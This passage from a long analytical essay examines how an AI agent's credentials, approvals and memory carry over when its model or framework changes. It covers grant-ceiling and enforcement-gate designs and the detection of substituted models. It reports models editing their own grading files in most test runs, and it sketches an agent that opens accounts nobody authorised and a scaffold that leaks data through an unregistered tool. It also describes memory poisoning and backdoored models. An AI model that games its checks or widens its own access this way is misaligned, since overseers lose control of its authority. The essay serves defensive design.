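Permissions can carry over even when the keys are left out. The Hermes tool also imports stored approvals, which aren't secrets. It carries over the setting for when the agent must ask before running a command, and it merges OpenClaw's list of allowed commands with any list Hermes already has, so the merged list can be longer than either original. A user may have allowed a command permanently after watching one model use it sensibly for a month, but the list records only the command, not the model that was using it.

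Services can also keep approvals. If the mail provider has recorded the department's consent for a client called "invoice agent", and framework Y connects as the same client, the provider might not ask for consent again.

Secrets can also reach the new agent through memory, even after a decision to exclude them. The Hermes tool merges OpenClaw's long-term memory and daily notes into one memory file, and the guide doesn't make this depend on the secrets option. The new agent therefore gets any password in those notes, and it may find others in old logs. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who plant false information or instructions in an agent's memory, and the planted content would move with the notes.

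Memory can also contain permissions in plain language, such as "Maria said I don't need to ask before reordering paper". The new model may treat this as a standing instruction, although Maria said it to a different system.

A secret, such as a key that a user pasted into the chat, can also stay in a conversation longer in Hermes than in OpenClaw. OpenClaw can reset conversations after a period of inactivity or once a day, but the tool doesn't import those timers, and a Hermes conversation continues until somebody resets it.

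The guide is less clear about whether the tool copies keys for MCP servers. It lists these servers' environment settings, where developers often put keys, among the things the tool copies, and doesn't mention the secrets option there. But elsewhere it says the tool won't copy any key that isn't on a short list. A company should check the preview for its own servers instead of relying on either statement.

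Some credentials can't be copied automatically. The user has to link WhatsApp again with a QR code and manually enter any key that OpenClaw fetched from a separate file or by running a command. These steps exist for technical reasons, but they also make someone consider each credential individually. Plugins and hooks, which are custom code, don't transfer either; the tool saves their configuration in an archive for the user to review. If the company had written its payment rule as a hook, the new system could be using the payments key while the rule was still inactive in that archive.

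### Access that the predecessor created

In the cases described so far, a person or organisation has given the agent all of its access. An agent can also create access for itself through a tool call that returns an API key, opens an account, starts a rented computer or launches another agent. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue that permission to make such a call doesn't settle whether the agent may use the result.

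In one example, a task is allowed to spend 20 dollars on one isolated computer with read-only access. The purchase passes every check because the price is within budget, the payment is valid and the provider delivers. But the computer comes with an administrator's credential and can reach outside networks, so the agent has far more authority than anyone meant to give it.

Zhu and Wang propose putting a broker, a trusted intermediary, between the agent and any resource it acquires. The broker first holds the new resource where the agent can't use it. It then queries the provider to find out what the resource can do, and compares the result with the grant's preset limits. If the resource is within those limits, the broker gives the agent a reference that works only through the broker, so the agent never receives the underlying credential. The broker checks again each time the agent tries to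 use the resource.

A refund doesn't destroy the credential that came with the purchase, so Zhu and Wang's design tracks payment and authority separately. By the same logic, a company that changes models and stops paying for model A hasn't ended the access that model A acquired.

Zhu and Wang also apply numerical limits across all live grants that share an issuer, a controlling party and a policy version. Suppose a policy allows one active helper agent, and the company issues a new grant for model B while model A's helper is still running. Their broker would stop model B from starting a second helper, whereas a system that counted helpers separately for each grant would allow it.

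Zhu and Wang's proof that the design is safe assumes that every acquisition and use of access goes through the broker. In their main test, the reference version accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Because they prepared the sequences themselves, the result suggests that the program follows its rules but doesn't show how often real agents acquire access in this way.

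The invoice agent has no broker. Suppose a supplier stops emailing invoices and asks customers to download them from a web portal. If the agent has a browser tool, it can sign up with the department's email address, open the confirmation message and save the new password in its memory. This may be a sensible way to get the invoices, but nobody at the company opened the account, so it won't appear on anyone's list of credentials when model B takes over.

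### Platforms with opposite defaults

Hosting platforms can settle carry-over through the way they assign identities. Microsoft Foundry, a service for building and running agents, has had both defaults.

Microsoft's *Agent identity* describes a system in which all unpublished agents in a project share one identity, so a new agent can use the roles that identity already has. Publishing an agent gives it its own identity, and the shared identity's roles "don't carry over", so an administrator has to assign each role again. Otherwise, tool calls that worked during development fail with authorisation errors, according to Microsoft's *Agent applications*.

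Microsoft now gives every new agent its own identity at creation, according to its *Migrate agent applications*. To give an older agent its own identity, somebody has to create a new agent from the same instructions, tools and model configuration, though Microsoft plans a way to upgrade agents in place.

An agent therefore needs new permissions when somebody publishes it under the older arrangement, and presumably when somebody creates it under the newer one. A new version of an existing agent seems to keep the permissions it had. SailPoint's *Microsoft Foundry Agent*, the documentation for an identity-management product that connects to Foundry, lists an identifier that all versions of an agent share. Microsoft also gives each agent a single endpoint, with a setting that selects the version behind it. A company can therefore apparently put model B into the next version of its invoice agent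 and keep every role. If it instead re-created the agent under the newer arrangement with model A and changed nothing else, the copy would get a new identity, and an administrator would presumably have to assign those roles again. The newer default thus depends on whether the company creates a new agent object in Foundry, which is a poor indicator of how differently the agent will behave.

Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes giving each agent its own identity, which lasts as long as the agent does. This should prevent an unrelated agent from inheriting the first agent's access, but a new model inside the same agent would presumably keep it.

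Requiring new permissions is the safer default because a forgotten permission then causes an error that somebody notices. However, Microsoft points out that some tools authenticate in other ways, such as with a fixed key or the user's own login, and a new agent identity doesn't change what those credentials allow. An administrator can also copy the old list of roles to the new identity with a short script. The company would then have a record of each assignment, but nobody would have considered whether the new agent needed it.

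Administrators may also fix an error by granting too much access. In Microsoft Q&A's *Foundry agent app ID keeps changing* (2026), a moderator told a customer that Foundry uses either the shared identity or the agent's own, depending on how the agent runs. If an administrator stops the errors by giving the missing roles to the shared identity, every agent that uses that identity gets them too.

### Unused and hard-coded credentials

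Companies can't review access that they have forgotten. Token Security uses the term "agentic chatbots" for assistants, such as custom GPTs and Microsoft Copilot agents, that employees have connected to company systems. It reports that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots it found had never been used but still had active access. It also reports that 51% of these chatbots' external actions use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. An external action here seems to be a configured connection to an outside service, not a single call.

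Token Security, a vendor, drew these figures from its own customers, who may differ from other companies, and *The Agentic Pulse* doesn't give the number of customers or chatbots covered. The company also has an interest in making the problem look large. In January 2026 it commissioned a survey of 418 respondents by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 82% of enterprises reported finding agents they hadn't known about.

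Even if the true numbers are much lower, unused chatbots with live access are a problem when the model changes. When a provider replaces the model behind one, the new model gets access that nobody has ever needed. Because nobody uses the chatbot, nobody will notice that it behaves differently. A hard-coded key makes this worse because it usually has no expiry date, so nobody has to approve the connection again.

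In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security, blames speed and convenience. He says the people who build these chatbots often work in sales or marketing, want a working demonstration, and understand passwords and API keys but not OAuth. He recommends supplying approved connections that use OAuth by default and treating the setup of an agent as a decision about access. The same reasoning applies to replacing the agent's model.

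### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from an AI chat agent called Drift to copy data from many companies. Although no model change caused the breach, it shows what can happen to a grant after the customer has stopped thinking about it.

Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, answers visitors on corporate websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

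Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 to 18 August, the attackers exported data from many companies' Salesforce accounts without exploiting any flaw in Salesforce itself. They then searched the data for passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets, which people had presumably typed into support requests and notes. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's access and refresh tokens. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025).

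The security company SpyCloud was one of the victims. Its *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes the company as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, but the token that connected Drift to its Salesforce data still existed and apparently still gave access after the contract ended. SpyCloud disconnected it after learning of the breach.

Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, treats the whole breach as a case of "authorization drift", in which credentials outlive the purpose they were issued for. That fits SpyCloud, but not the many victims that were still using Drift and wanted the connection to work. Their problem was that a supplier held a powerful token and lost it. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software.

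The response to the token theft shows how easily people can renew a grant without really deciding to. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft asked customers on 20 August to reauthenticate the connection without telling them about the theft. A customer who complied would have given Drift fresh access without knowing the best reason to refuse. Eight days later, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

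A supplier can replace the model inside a product like Drift without getting new tokens from its customers. SpyCloud's old token could have passed to a new chat model without anyone at SpyCloud knowing, just as it passed to the attackers.

### What would pass to model B

In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, who runs the identity-security company Orchid, recommends an inventory for each agent. It covers the agent's owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, its credentials, its effective authority and its behaviour in use. Effective authority is what the credentials actually allow, whatever the original purpose was.

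The invented company can start with the credentials and what they allow. Suppose framework X reads the mailbox's refresh token from a vault, and the agent opened the portal account described above. Suppose also that a clerk, tired of approving small payments, has told the agent it may always pay known suppliers up to 500 euros without asking. A developer now imports everything into framework Y and switches to model B.

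| Item | How it reaches model B | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox refresh token | Framework Y logs in to the same vault | Reading the department's mail and writing to anyone, with a new access token every 60 minutes |
| Order-database key | The developer copies the configuration file | Reading and changing every order |
| Payments key | The developer copies the environment variables | Payments of up to 10,000 euros a day |
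| The clerk's approval | Framework Y imports the approval settings | Payments of up to 500 euros to known suppliers without asking |
| Supplier portal password | Framework Y imports the agent's memory | Access to an account that nobody at the company opened |
| Second copy of the database key | Model B reads an old error log | Changing orders, even if the company gives framework Y a read-only key |

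The items are more dangerous together than they look individually. The clerk's approval and the daily cap allow 20 payments of 500 euros a day that no person sees. If the list of known suppliers is in the order database, the database key also lets model B add a name to it. The rule against paying accounts less than a week old is not carried over from framework X.

The company can use its records to fill in the other parts of Katmor's inventory, but not the entry for the agent's behaviour. It may have a year of logs, but they cover model A in framework X, so the behaviour entry has to stay blank for model B.

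## What a permission is attached to

A credential's binding specifies what the credential belongs to, and so determines which changes to an agent will stop it from working. None of the access that passed to model B was bound to model A or framework X. The mailbox token belongs to a registered client, the two keys work for whoever holds them, and the clerk's approval is stored in a settings file.

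A credential keeps working after a change that somebody should have considered if its binding is too loose, and if the binding is too tight, somebody has to approve the credential again after every change, even those that make no practical difference. South warns that people who get too many approval requests start approving them by reflex, so a very tight binding can give little more protection than a loose one.

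### Precedents in ordinary software

Some Intel processors have a feature called SGX, which runs a program in a protected area of memory known as an enclave. An enclave can seal data, which means encrypting it so that only an enclave that meets the programmer's criteria can read it later.

The strict option binds the data to a hash of the enclave's code and initial contents. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a longer input, and changing a single character gives a different fingerprint. Even a one-line bug fix therefore locks the new version out of the old version's data, unless the old version is still available to transfer the data.

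The looser option binds the data to the enclave's signer, a product number and a security version number. A later version from the same signer can read data sealed by an earlier one, but not the reverse, so an attacker can't get at newer data by reinstalling a version with a known vulnerability.

Phones and browsers also attach permissions to successive versions of software from one publisher. An updated app from the same developer keeps the permissions the user has already granted, and the phone prompts the user only when the app requests more access, such as to the microphone. If an update to a Chrome extension needs significant new permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. Neither system prompts the user when a new version uses its existing permissions differently. If a developer sells an extension that can read every web page, the buyer can release an update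 that collects passwords without requesting new permissions.

By the phone's rule, replacing model A with model B is an update that asks for nothing new, so nobody would hear about it.

### User accounts and service accounts

A credential bound to a user's account keeps working through any change to the agent, but a change involving the user can break it. If the invoice agent uses Maria's login, it loses access when Maria moves to the sales department.

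A service account solves Maria's problem, but any software that holds its key can use the account. Workload identity is narrower because the platform checks the running program before issuing a certificate. SPIRE is the standard software for issuing SPIFFE identities. According to Otsuka and colleagues, it can check the process's operating-system user and service account, the digest (a hash) of its packaged software image, and details of the cloud machine.

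How tight this binding is depends on which of those properties the company registers. If it registers only the service account, framework Y can start under that account and receive framework X's identity. If it registers the image digest, framework Y gets no identity until somebody registers its digest, but framework X also loses its identity after a routine security patch. Neither choice covers a rented model, which isn't part of the image.

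### The case for leaving the model out

Supporters of workload identity make a good case that an agent's identity should stay the same when its model changes. Otsuka and colleagues describe treating agents as workloads as the dominant response among standards bodies, and cite an IETF draft called AIMS as its main statement. An agent may run for a few seconds, exist as thousands of identical copies and act differently when given the same prompt twice. Its behaviour therefore can't identify it, but a platform can verify its process and link it to the person or organisation responsible.

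Workload identity also leaves no long-lived secret for a developer to copy into framework Y. Otsuka and colleagues report that HashiCorp's Vault accepts such an identity in place of a stored password, and that the company Block runs the full arrangement in production. A stable identity is also easier to administer because it can have one entry in a register and a named owner. On this view, whether model B may make payments should be set in the authorisation rules, and giving every model a new identity would only confuse the records.

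The argument works if the authorisation rules take the model into account. South suggests an "enhanced service account", whose identity token also lists the agent's model, provider and version so that a service can base rules on them. But somebody has to keep those labels accurate, because a token labelled "model A" will keep that label after the company's model name starts referring to a different model.

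Stronger protection of the key doesn't change this. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes keeping each agent's key in secure hardware, where nobody can copy it, and making it work with only one service. A person signs a mandate that lists the permitted services and actions and an expiry date. In the design, which Ganesan hasn't built, the mandate has no entry for the model, so model B could use the key under model A's mandate. The cloud version releases keys only to an environment whose measurement matches an expected value. That would stop an altered scaffold from getting the key, but it wouldn't detect a change of rented model, because a rented model runs outside the measured environment.

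### Binding to a list of tools

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, binds access to what the agent is able to do. Zhou's capability-bound certificate is a signed file with these fields:

- the agent's identity and public key, and the identity of whoever issued the certificate
- the model's provider, name and version
- a list of tools, each with an identifier, a version, a hash and its permissions
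- limits on the sensitivity of the credentials the agent may use, on further delegation, on permitted models and on the rate of use
- a commitment about how closely the agent's outputs can be reproduced
- start and end times, and the issuer's signature

The issuer puts the tool list into a standard order and computes one hash over all of it. When the agent asks to use a credential, a verifier hashes the agent's current tools in the same way. If the result differs from the certified hash, the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises the new list.

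Suppose the invoice agent's certificate lists its mail, database and payment tools. If framework Y adds a tool for running shell commands, the hashes no longer match and the payments key becomes unusable. This check catches a change that a service account would miss, but it also blocks access if framework Y supplies the same three tools with slightly different code that does the same things.

A matching hash still leaves much unverified. The certificate has no field for the agent's standing instructions. The tool list is also much less informative when it includes a tool that runs arbitrary code, and Zhou accepts that knowing an agent can run code isn't enough to predict what code it will run. The verifier also needs an accurate copy of the current tool list and can't safely rely on the agent to provide one.

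Frequent updates are a practical problem. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls this negligible because each takes less than 100 microseconds of computing time. But if a person reviews each change for five minutes, the total is about 43 hours a year for one agent. Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically and entries that accept a range of tool versions. Both save time but weaken the rule that every change needs a new authorisation.

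The tool hash doesn't cover the model. Zhou includes the model in the agent's certificate but checks it separately by comparing names. In one test, the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 while the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the check caught the mismatch. The system also caught six other staged attacks, while a comparison system using only OAuth caught none. Zhou designed the attacks and the defences together, so the perfect score mainly shows that the checks work as intended.

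### Telling models apart by their replies

Comparing names doesn't help if the agent reports the certified model's name while running a different model. Zhou proposes detecting this by replay, which means sending the recorded prompt to the certified model again and checking whether the new reply matches the recorded one. Replay is only useful if a model gives similar answers to the same prompt, so Zhou tested nine models from seven providers with the sampling temperature set to zero, which should minimise random variation.

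The study made 15,120 comparisons between replies. The main score, CharMatch, is the share of character positions where two replies have the same character. One extra word near the start shifts everything after it, so two replies with the same meaning can score very low.

| Model | Average match with its own earlier replies |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
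| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

The highest consistency score is 5.8 times the lowest. Replies from different models had an average match score of 0.114, so a substitute for Haiku should be obvious immediately, while a substitute for Kimi might be hard to distinguish from Kimi's normal variation. Three of the four least consistent models reason before they answer, which suggests that substitutions may be harder to detect in agents built on reasoning models.

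Zhou reports that a threshold of 0.146 on this score best separates genuine from substituted models, with a Youden's J of 0.572. Youden's J is one minus the sum of the rates of missed substitutions and false alarms, so those two rates would total about 43% if a company judged single pairs of replies.

Using more prompts helps. For Kimi, the two averages differ by 0.055, and single scores have a standard deviation of 0.233. Roughly 160 independent prompts would make that difference three times the standard error, assuming the substitute matched Kimi as poorly as an unrelated model does.

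Zhou also calculates what a clean run of checks can establish. If a substitute gives a visibly different answer to a share p of prompts, its chance of passing n independent checks is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 1%, the company can rule out p with 99% confidence. Fifty clean checks rule out any share above about 9%, and 200 rule out any above 2.3%. If the invoice agent calls its model 500 times a day, a substitute could pass 200 checks and still give 11 visibly different answers a day. The formula also requires every check to pass, and a genuine model that answers inconsistently will rarely pass them all. A model that matches itself on 90% of prompts has about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 in a row.

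There are other reasons for caution about the study. Zhou describes 100 prompts repeated ten times on nine models, which makes 9,000 calls, but reports 5,400. The calls went through OpenRouter, a service that can send requests for an open model to different hosts, so some of the variation may come from the hosts. Separation was weakest for JSON, the structured text format that agents usually use for tool calls. Same-model matches in JSON were only 2.6 times as high as cross-model ones. When the calls are identical, the tools would receive the same request from either model, but the company is worried about the occasional call that differs.

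More importantly, the study compared distinct models, while a silent update usually replaces a model with a close relative. A second experiment came closer to this case by training hidden backdoors into three small open models. Ten prompts caught about 99% of the altered versions. But the altered models matched their originals at only 0.057, less closely than unrelated models in the main study matched each other, so the training may have been unusually disruptive. Zhou acknowledges that subtler methods could be harder to detect.

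Replay also requires access to the certified model. If a provider has already replaced it, sending the old prompt again compares the new model with itself, so the check passes. A company that rents a model would have to save replies from before the change and repeat the same prompts regularly. Even then, a mismatch could come from new hardware at the provider rather than a new model.

Better evidence would have to come from the provider. Some processors can attest to the software they run, but Zhou notes that most hosted model services don't offer this. Proving mathematically that a particular model produced a reply takes about 120 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For now, a company that rents a frontier model mostly has to trust what the provider says is running.

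### Binding to an exact configuration

A tighter binding covers the model, the tools and the instructions together. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) applies this to agents that use services with terms of use. Before using a service, the agent reads the terms, records whether it understands and accepts each clause, and attaches a hash of its configuration. The hash covers the model's identifier, the tool list and the settings that affect the agent's reasoning, such as the standing instructions and the temperature.

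Three events can then require new consent: the service changes its terms, the agent's configuration hash changes, or the agent starts acting for a different person. Kadaboina includes the hash change because the model that agreed to the terms may not be the one that later acts. A new model might, for example, read a ban on "aggregation" more narrowly than the old one did.

The service chooses which changes require new consent. A financial service might require it after a change on either side, while a low-risk service might require it only when its own terms change. Kadaboina's demonstration used the second setting, under which a change of model doesn't require new consent. When a change of model does require it, the new model gives consent itself unless the operator adds a review step. If the invoice agent moved to model B, model B would read and accept the payments service's terms without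 anyone at the company having to make a decision.

A test program explored the design's possible states, within set limits, and found none in which an agent whose hash had changed used a service without renewed consent. But Kadaboina acknowledges that the agent reports its own hash and the service can't verify it. Kadaboina also leaves open what should count as a material change. At present, correcting a comma in the instructions requires new consent, as does changing the model.

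In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a check that refuses to run an unapproved configuration. It compares the current model, a selected tool and a hash of the instructions with their approved values. In one attack, they secretly replaced the agent's model with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the check, the substitute did the work in every trial. With the check, every trial ended before the model ran.

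This was a simulation in which eight invented organisations ran inside a single program, and the check read the running model's name from that same program. The jump from 0% to 100% shows that comparing two values works when neither has been falsified. Nguyen and Husain have also released software in which one organisation's agent sends a signed report of its configuration to another's, but the results don't come from it. An attacker who controls the computer running the agent can falsify these reports.

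Hashing a model's name adds no information about the weights behind it. If a company rents a model under a "latest" alias, the hash stays the same through every update. Otsuka and colleagues mention a proposal to include a hash of the model's weights in the agent's identity, which would reveal any change to them. This requires access to the weights, so it suits a company that runs an open model on its own machines.

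### Binding to a line of versions

The company could instead approve a line of versions, such as current and future releases of one provider's small model. Phones treat apps this way, and Zhou's version ranges do the same for tools. The agent then keeps its access through routine updates without anyone approving them.

When a permission is attached to a model line, any change the publisher makes within that line goes unnoticed. Models in the same family can still behave differently, as the jump in successful attacks from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Luna showed. Harmless changes break access if they leave the line, such as renting the same open model from a different host when the binding names the host, or moving to another provider's model that resists attacks better.

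SGX's version number is only partly useful here. A minimum version would stop an attacker from bringing back a weak old model, but it would also stop the company from returning to model A if model B performed badly. A customer renting a model also has no signed package to check. The encrypted connection shows that the company has reached its provider, but the provider decides which model the name refers to.

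### Four hard cases

The table shows whether a credential would keep working under each binding after four kinds of change. "Tool list" means Zhou's tool hash without the separate check of the model's name.

| Binding | Hosted model updated under the same name | Fallback to another model mid-session | Same tool name, new code | Change to memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Works | Works | Works | Works |
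| Service account or workload identity | Works | Works | Works, unless the tool is in an image whose digest the platform checks | Works |
| Tool list | Works | Works | Stops if the list includes a hash of the tool's code | Works |
| Exact configuration | Works, unless the check reads the specific version | Stops if the check runs at every step | Depends on how the check identifies tools | Works |
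| Line of versions | Works | Works within the line | Works if the tool's new version is in an approved range | Works |

**A hosted model updated under the same name.** This problem is easier to handle when the name is an alias, because the scaffold receives the specific model's name in the reply's metadata before it carries out the tool call. It can compare that name with the approved model's and refuse the call if they differ, which an audit at the end of the month would be too late to do. This check relies on the provider to report the model correctly. If the provider changes the weights or settings without changing the specific name, the company can only use replay, despite its weaknesses.

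Many scaffolds send a request to a second model when the first is unavailable. The invoice agent might therefore switch models mid-session, starting a payment with model A and finishing the job with model C. Nguyen and Husain's simulated check ran only once, when a request first arrived, so it would have missed the switch. A check at every step would catch it, but stopping the job halfway can do damage. If the agent has paid an invoice and can't mark the order as paid, the next run may pay it again. A company that wants a fallback should approve the second model in advance, or limit it to finishing records and writing to staff.

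**New code under an unchanged tool name.** In Zhou's method, the certificate for an open-source tool contains a hash of the source code, so any edit, even a corrected comment, stops access. For a closed tool, the hash covers only the public description (its name, version and input format). The supplier of a payment tool could start sending copies of invoices elsewhere without changing any of these. Nguyen and Husain's simulation matched the tool by its module and function names, so by their description, new code under the same names would pass.

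None of the bindings detects a change to memory alone. Zhou leaves memory out of the hash because it changes with every conversation and the agent would otherwise keep losing access. Kadaboina's hash covers the settings for retrieving stored text but not the text itself. Yet a change to memory can alter what the agent does. For example, a new note saying that a supplier has changed its bank account could lead the agent to redirect a payment, even though its model, tools and instructions stay the same.

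Zhou's system can trace poisoned content afterwards through its logs but doesn't block it in real time. The company can protect the payment without hashing the agent's memory by having the payments service accept only bank accounts that a staff member has confirmed. That limit applies whatever the agent's memory contains and whichever model processes the note.

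## When a permission survives a change of model or scaffold

Whatever a credential is bound to, someone has to decide which changes should stop it from working. The company could cancel the invoice agent's access after every change or after none, and either rule would be easy to administer. For any rule in between, the company needs a reason to treat one change differently from another.

### The argument for checking again

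The case for re-checking old permissions has three premises:

1. Whoever granted the permission relied on a judgement about a particular system and its use.
2. A change of model or scaffold can alter something that the judgement relied on.
3. A permission is justified only while the judgement behind it holds.

If these premises are true, somebody should check after a relevant change whether the judgement still holds. This doesn't mean the company must cancel the permission, and it may leave everything in place after the check.

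The first premise best fits permissions that were granted carefully. Zhang and Zhang write that a user authorises an agent under particular memory, tools, workflow, task, expected effects and enforcement conditions. The manager who allowed payments of 10,000 euros a day may have watched model A match 300 invoices and known that framework X blocked payments to new accounts. Many real permissions are granted with much less thought, as when someone clicks "allow" to get a demonstration working. But this hardly supports carrying the permission over, because the person made no judgement that could extend to the successor.

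The attack tests on 13 models support the second premise by showing that models can use the same access very differently. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates the validity of old evidence from its applicability. In one example, an evaluation of model M1 supports a claim about the model, and that claim supports permission to trade with real money. If an untested model M2 replaces M1, the evaluation is still a valid record of M1 but may no longer apply to the system that is trading. The agent can keep its access if other evidence is enough. Shajari also points out that a large change may be irrelevant if no permission depends on it, while a small configuration edit may matter a great deal.

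The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because some permissions outlast the reasons for them. A landlord who chose a tenant for her steady job usually can't end the lease when she loses it. But she has arranged her life around the lease, and the invoice agent has no comparable claim to the payments key. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) criticises systems that treat consent as a single event, and argues that consent can't be static when agents are involved.

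### Access that belongs to a role

One objection is that access belongs to the job. When a clerk leaves the accounts department, the replacement gets the same access, and nobody asks whether the new clerk will use it the same way. Model B is doing model A's job, so it should get model A's permissions.

Companies check new clerks through interviews, references and probation. Shajari adds that an employee's access is only one part of a system of control that also includes supervision, professional obligations and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation. Software can reproduce some of these controls. It can require a second approval to separate duties, and it can enforce a written procedure as a rule. But an agent has no career to protect, and a company can't assume that it will recognise an exceptional case and hold back, as a good clerk might.

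The job doesn't change with the model, so the role is a sensible guide to the most access that any system doing the work could need. But the role alone doesn't justify giving an untested system all of that access on its first day.

### Limits strict enough for any model

A harder objection is that it may not matter which model proposes the actions if the limits are strict enough, for example if the payments service accepts only confirmed bank accounts and the database accepts only one kind of change.

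Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, develop a formal version of this view. Their agent can learn anything, but a gate outside it works out the effect of each proposed action and refuses any effect above a fixed ceiling. They prove that, over a run of n checks, the probability of any effect above the ceiling is at most

δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

The terms are the chances that the gate misjudges an effect, that something bypasses the gate, and that someone replaces the ceiling undetected. None of them depends on what the agent has learned.

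The gate was tested on two small open models that were fixing code. Without it, one model tried to edit the files used to grade it in 27% of runs and the other in 31%. On its hardest task, each model tried this in all 12 runs. With the gate, no forbidden edit went through. But the quality of the gate matters a lot. Across 32 disguised attacks, a gate that judged actions only by name let through 75%, while one that also tracked which files each action actually opened let through none.

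The proof holds only if the gate rarely underestimates an action's effect. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that building such a gate for a completely open range of actions is impossible in general. They also wrote the 32 attacks themselves. Even a perfect gate would have to allow the actions the work requires, and a model can do damage with those. The invoice agent could stay within every limit and still pay a confirmed supplier 8,000 euros for goods that never arrived.

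The objection is therefore strongest for an agent with a single narrow tool, like the one that can only mark orders "matched" or "query".

### Approval fatigue

The last objection is that requiring a new approval after every change would lead people to approve requests reflexively, as South warned. Zhang and Zhang accept that a narrow, fixed grant can have this effect. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that tests of authorisation systems also count the legitimate work those systems delay or reject, since a system that blocks many requests isn't necessarily working well.

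This is a good reason not to ask after every change. A company can make fewer requests by deciding in advance which changes don't need anyone's attention, and Zhang and Zhang's model includes a list for this purpose.

### Three questions about a grant

Zhang and Zhang separate three questions:

1. Did the agent or its task change in a way that is relevant to this grant?
2. If the grant is still valid, what authority should be active now?
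3. What authority may the agent never exceed, whatever evidence appears later?

The transition envelope lists the kinds of change that a grant may survive. The person or organisation that makes the grant fixes the list at that time. Each later change gets a label, such as "model update" or "tool added". If any label since the grant began is missing from the list, an enforcement point suspends the grant before the next action it covers. The rule applies to every change since the grant began, so switching back to model A wouldn't by itself restore a grant that lapsed when model B arrived.

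The effect ceiling, B, is the maximum set of effects the permission allows. Each effect consists of a type of action and the resources it touches, such as changing the payment status of an order. Only a new grant from the user can replace B. Numerical limits are separate conditions.

Active authority is the part of B that is switched on at the moment. It can change because the task's needs change. A coding agent needs no access to the public repository while it tests code, but does need it to publish the result, even though the model, scaffold and tools are the same. Whenever the software around the agent proposes a new set of permissions, the enforcement point applies one rule:

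active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means that only effects in both sets remain. Suppose the invoice agent's B contains five effects: reading mail, writing to suppliers, reading orders, marking orders as paid, and paying confirmed suppliers. Only the two reading effects are active while the agent matches invoices. When it finishes, framework Y proposes to keep these and add marking orders as paid, paying confirmed suppliers, and changing order amounts. The rule removes changing order amounts because it isn't in B.

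The other two additions also need evidence. The grant specifies in advance what evidence is enough, such as an exact match between the invoice and the order. Reducing active authority never needs evidence, but exchanging one effect for another does, because the agent gains something it didn't have.

### Why mutation can't raise the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang call any single change to the agent or its circumstances a mutation. Their non-amplification theorem holds that no mutation can extend the agent's effects beyond what the user granted. The compact proof is a chain of three inclusions, where ⊆ means "is contained in":

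actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ B

- The actual effects are within the requested effects if the enforcement point's description of each request covers everything the action will really do.
- The requested effects are within the active authority because the enforcement point checks this before it allows the action.
- The active authority is within B because of the intersection rule.

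Since the chain holds for every allowed action, it also holds for the whole run. The proof doesn't depend on which model is used, so the result still holds when the model changes.

The theorem has four main assumptions: every effect the grant covers passes through the enforcement point, requests never understate their effects, helper agents stay within a ceiling the user issued, and the agent cannot alter the enforcement point.

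In practice, the first inclusion is the hardest to guarantee. Zhang and Zhang construct an example in which a scaffold loads a new network tool without notifying the enforcement point. The agent then asks to run a local test, which its grant allows, but the test's output goes to an outside server. Each repetition sends out more data, even though the enforcement point applies its rules correctly.

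A more cautious enforcement point would also check what an agent could achieve by combining permitted actions. No program can calculate this exactly in general, because the permitted actions may include running other programs. A real system has to overestimate what the agent could achieve, so it will sometimes block harmless work.

The theorem limits the kinds of effect that can occur, but it doesn't control where information goes. An agent could read a secret under one grant and reveal it in a message sent under another. The theorem also doesn't prevent copies of a grant from adding up. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and has two successors, both within its transition envelope. If each successor receives the old grant, together they can spend 200.

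### When a grant lapses with every effect in bounds

The envelope and the ceiling are independent checks, which gives four combinations.

| | Proposed authority stays within B | Proposed authority goes beyond B |
|---|---|---|
| **Every change is on the envelope's list** | The grant continues. Example: a routine model update with the same permissions | The grant continues without the excess. Example: after a routine update, the framework also proposes changing order amounts |
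| **Some change is missing from the list** | The grant lapses until somebody reviews it. Example: a new provider's model with the same tools and permissions | The grant lapses, and B would have excluded the excess anyway. Example: a new provider's model and a tool for running shell commands |

Zhang and Zhang focus mainly on the bottom-left cell. They note that switching providers may leave the reachable effects unchanged, but the new system may "still not be the principal the user approved".

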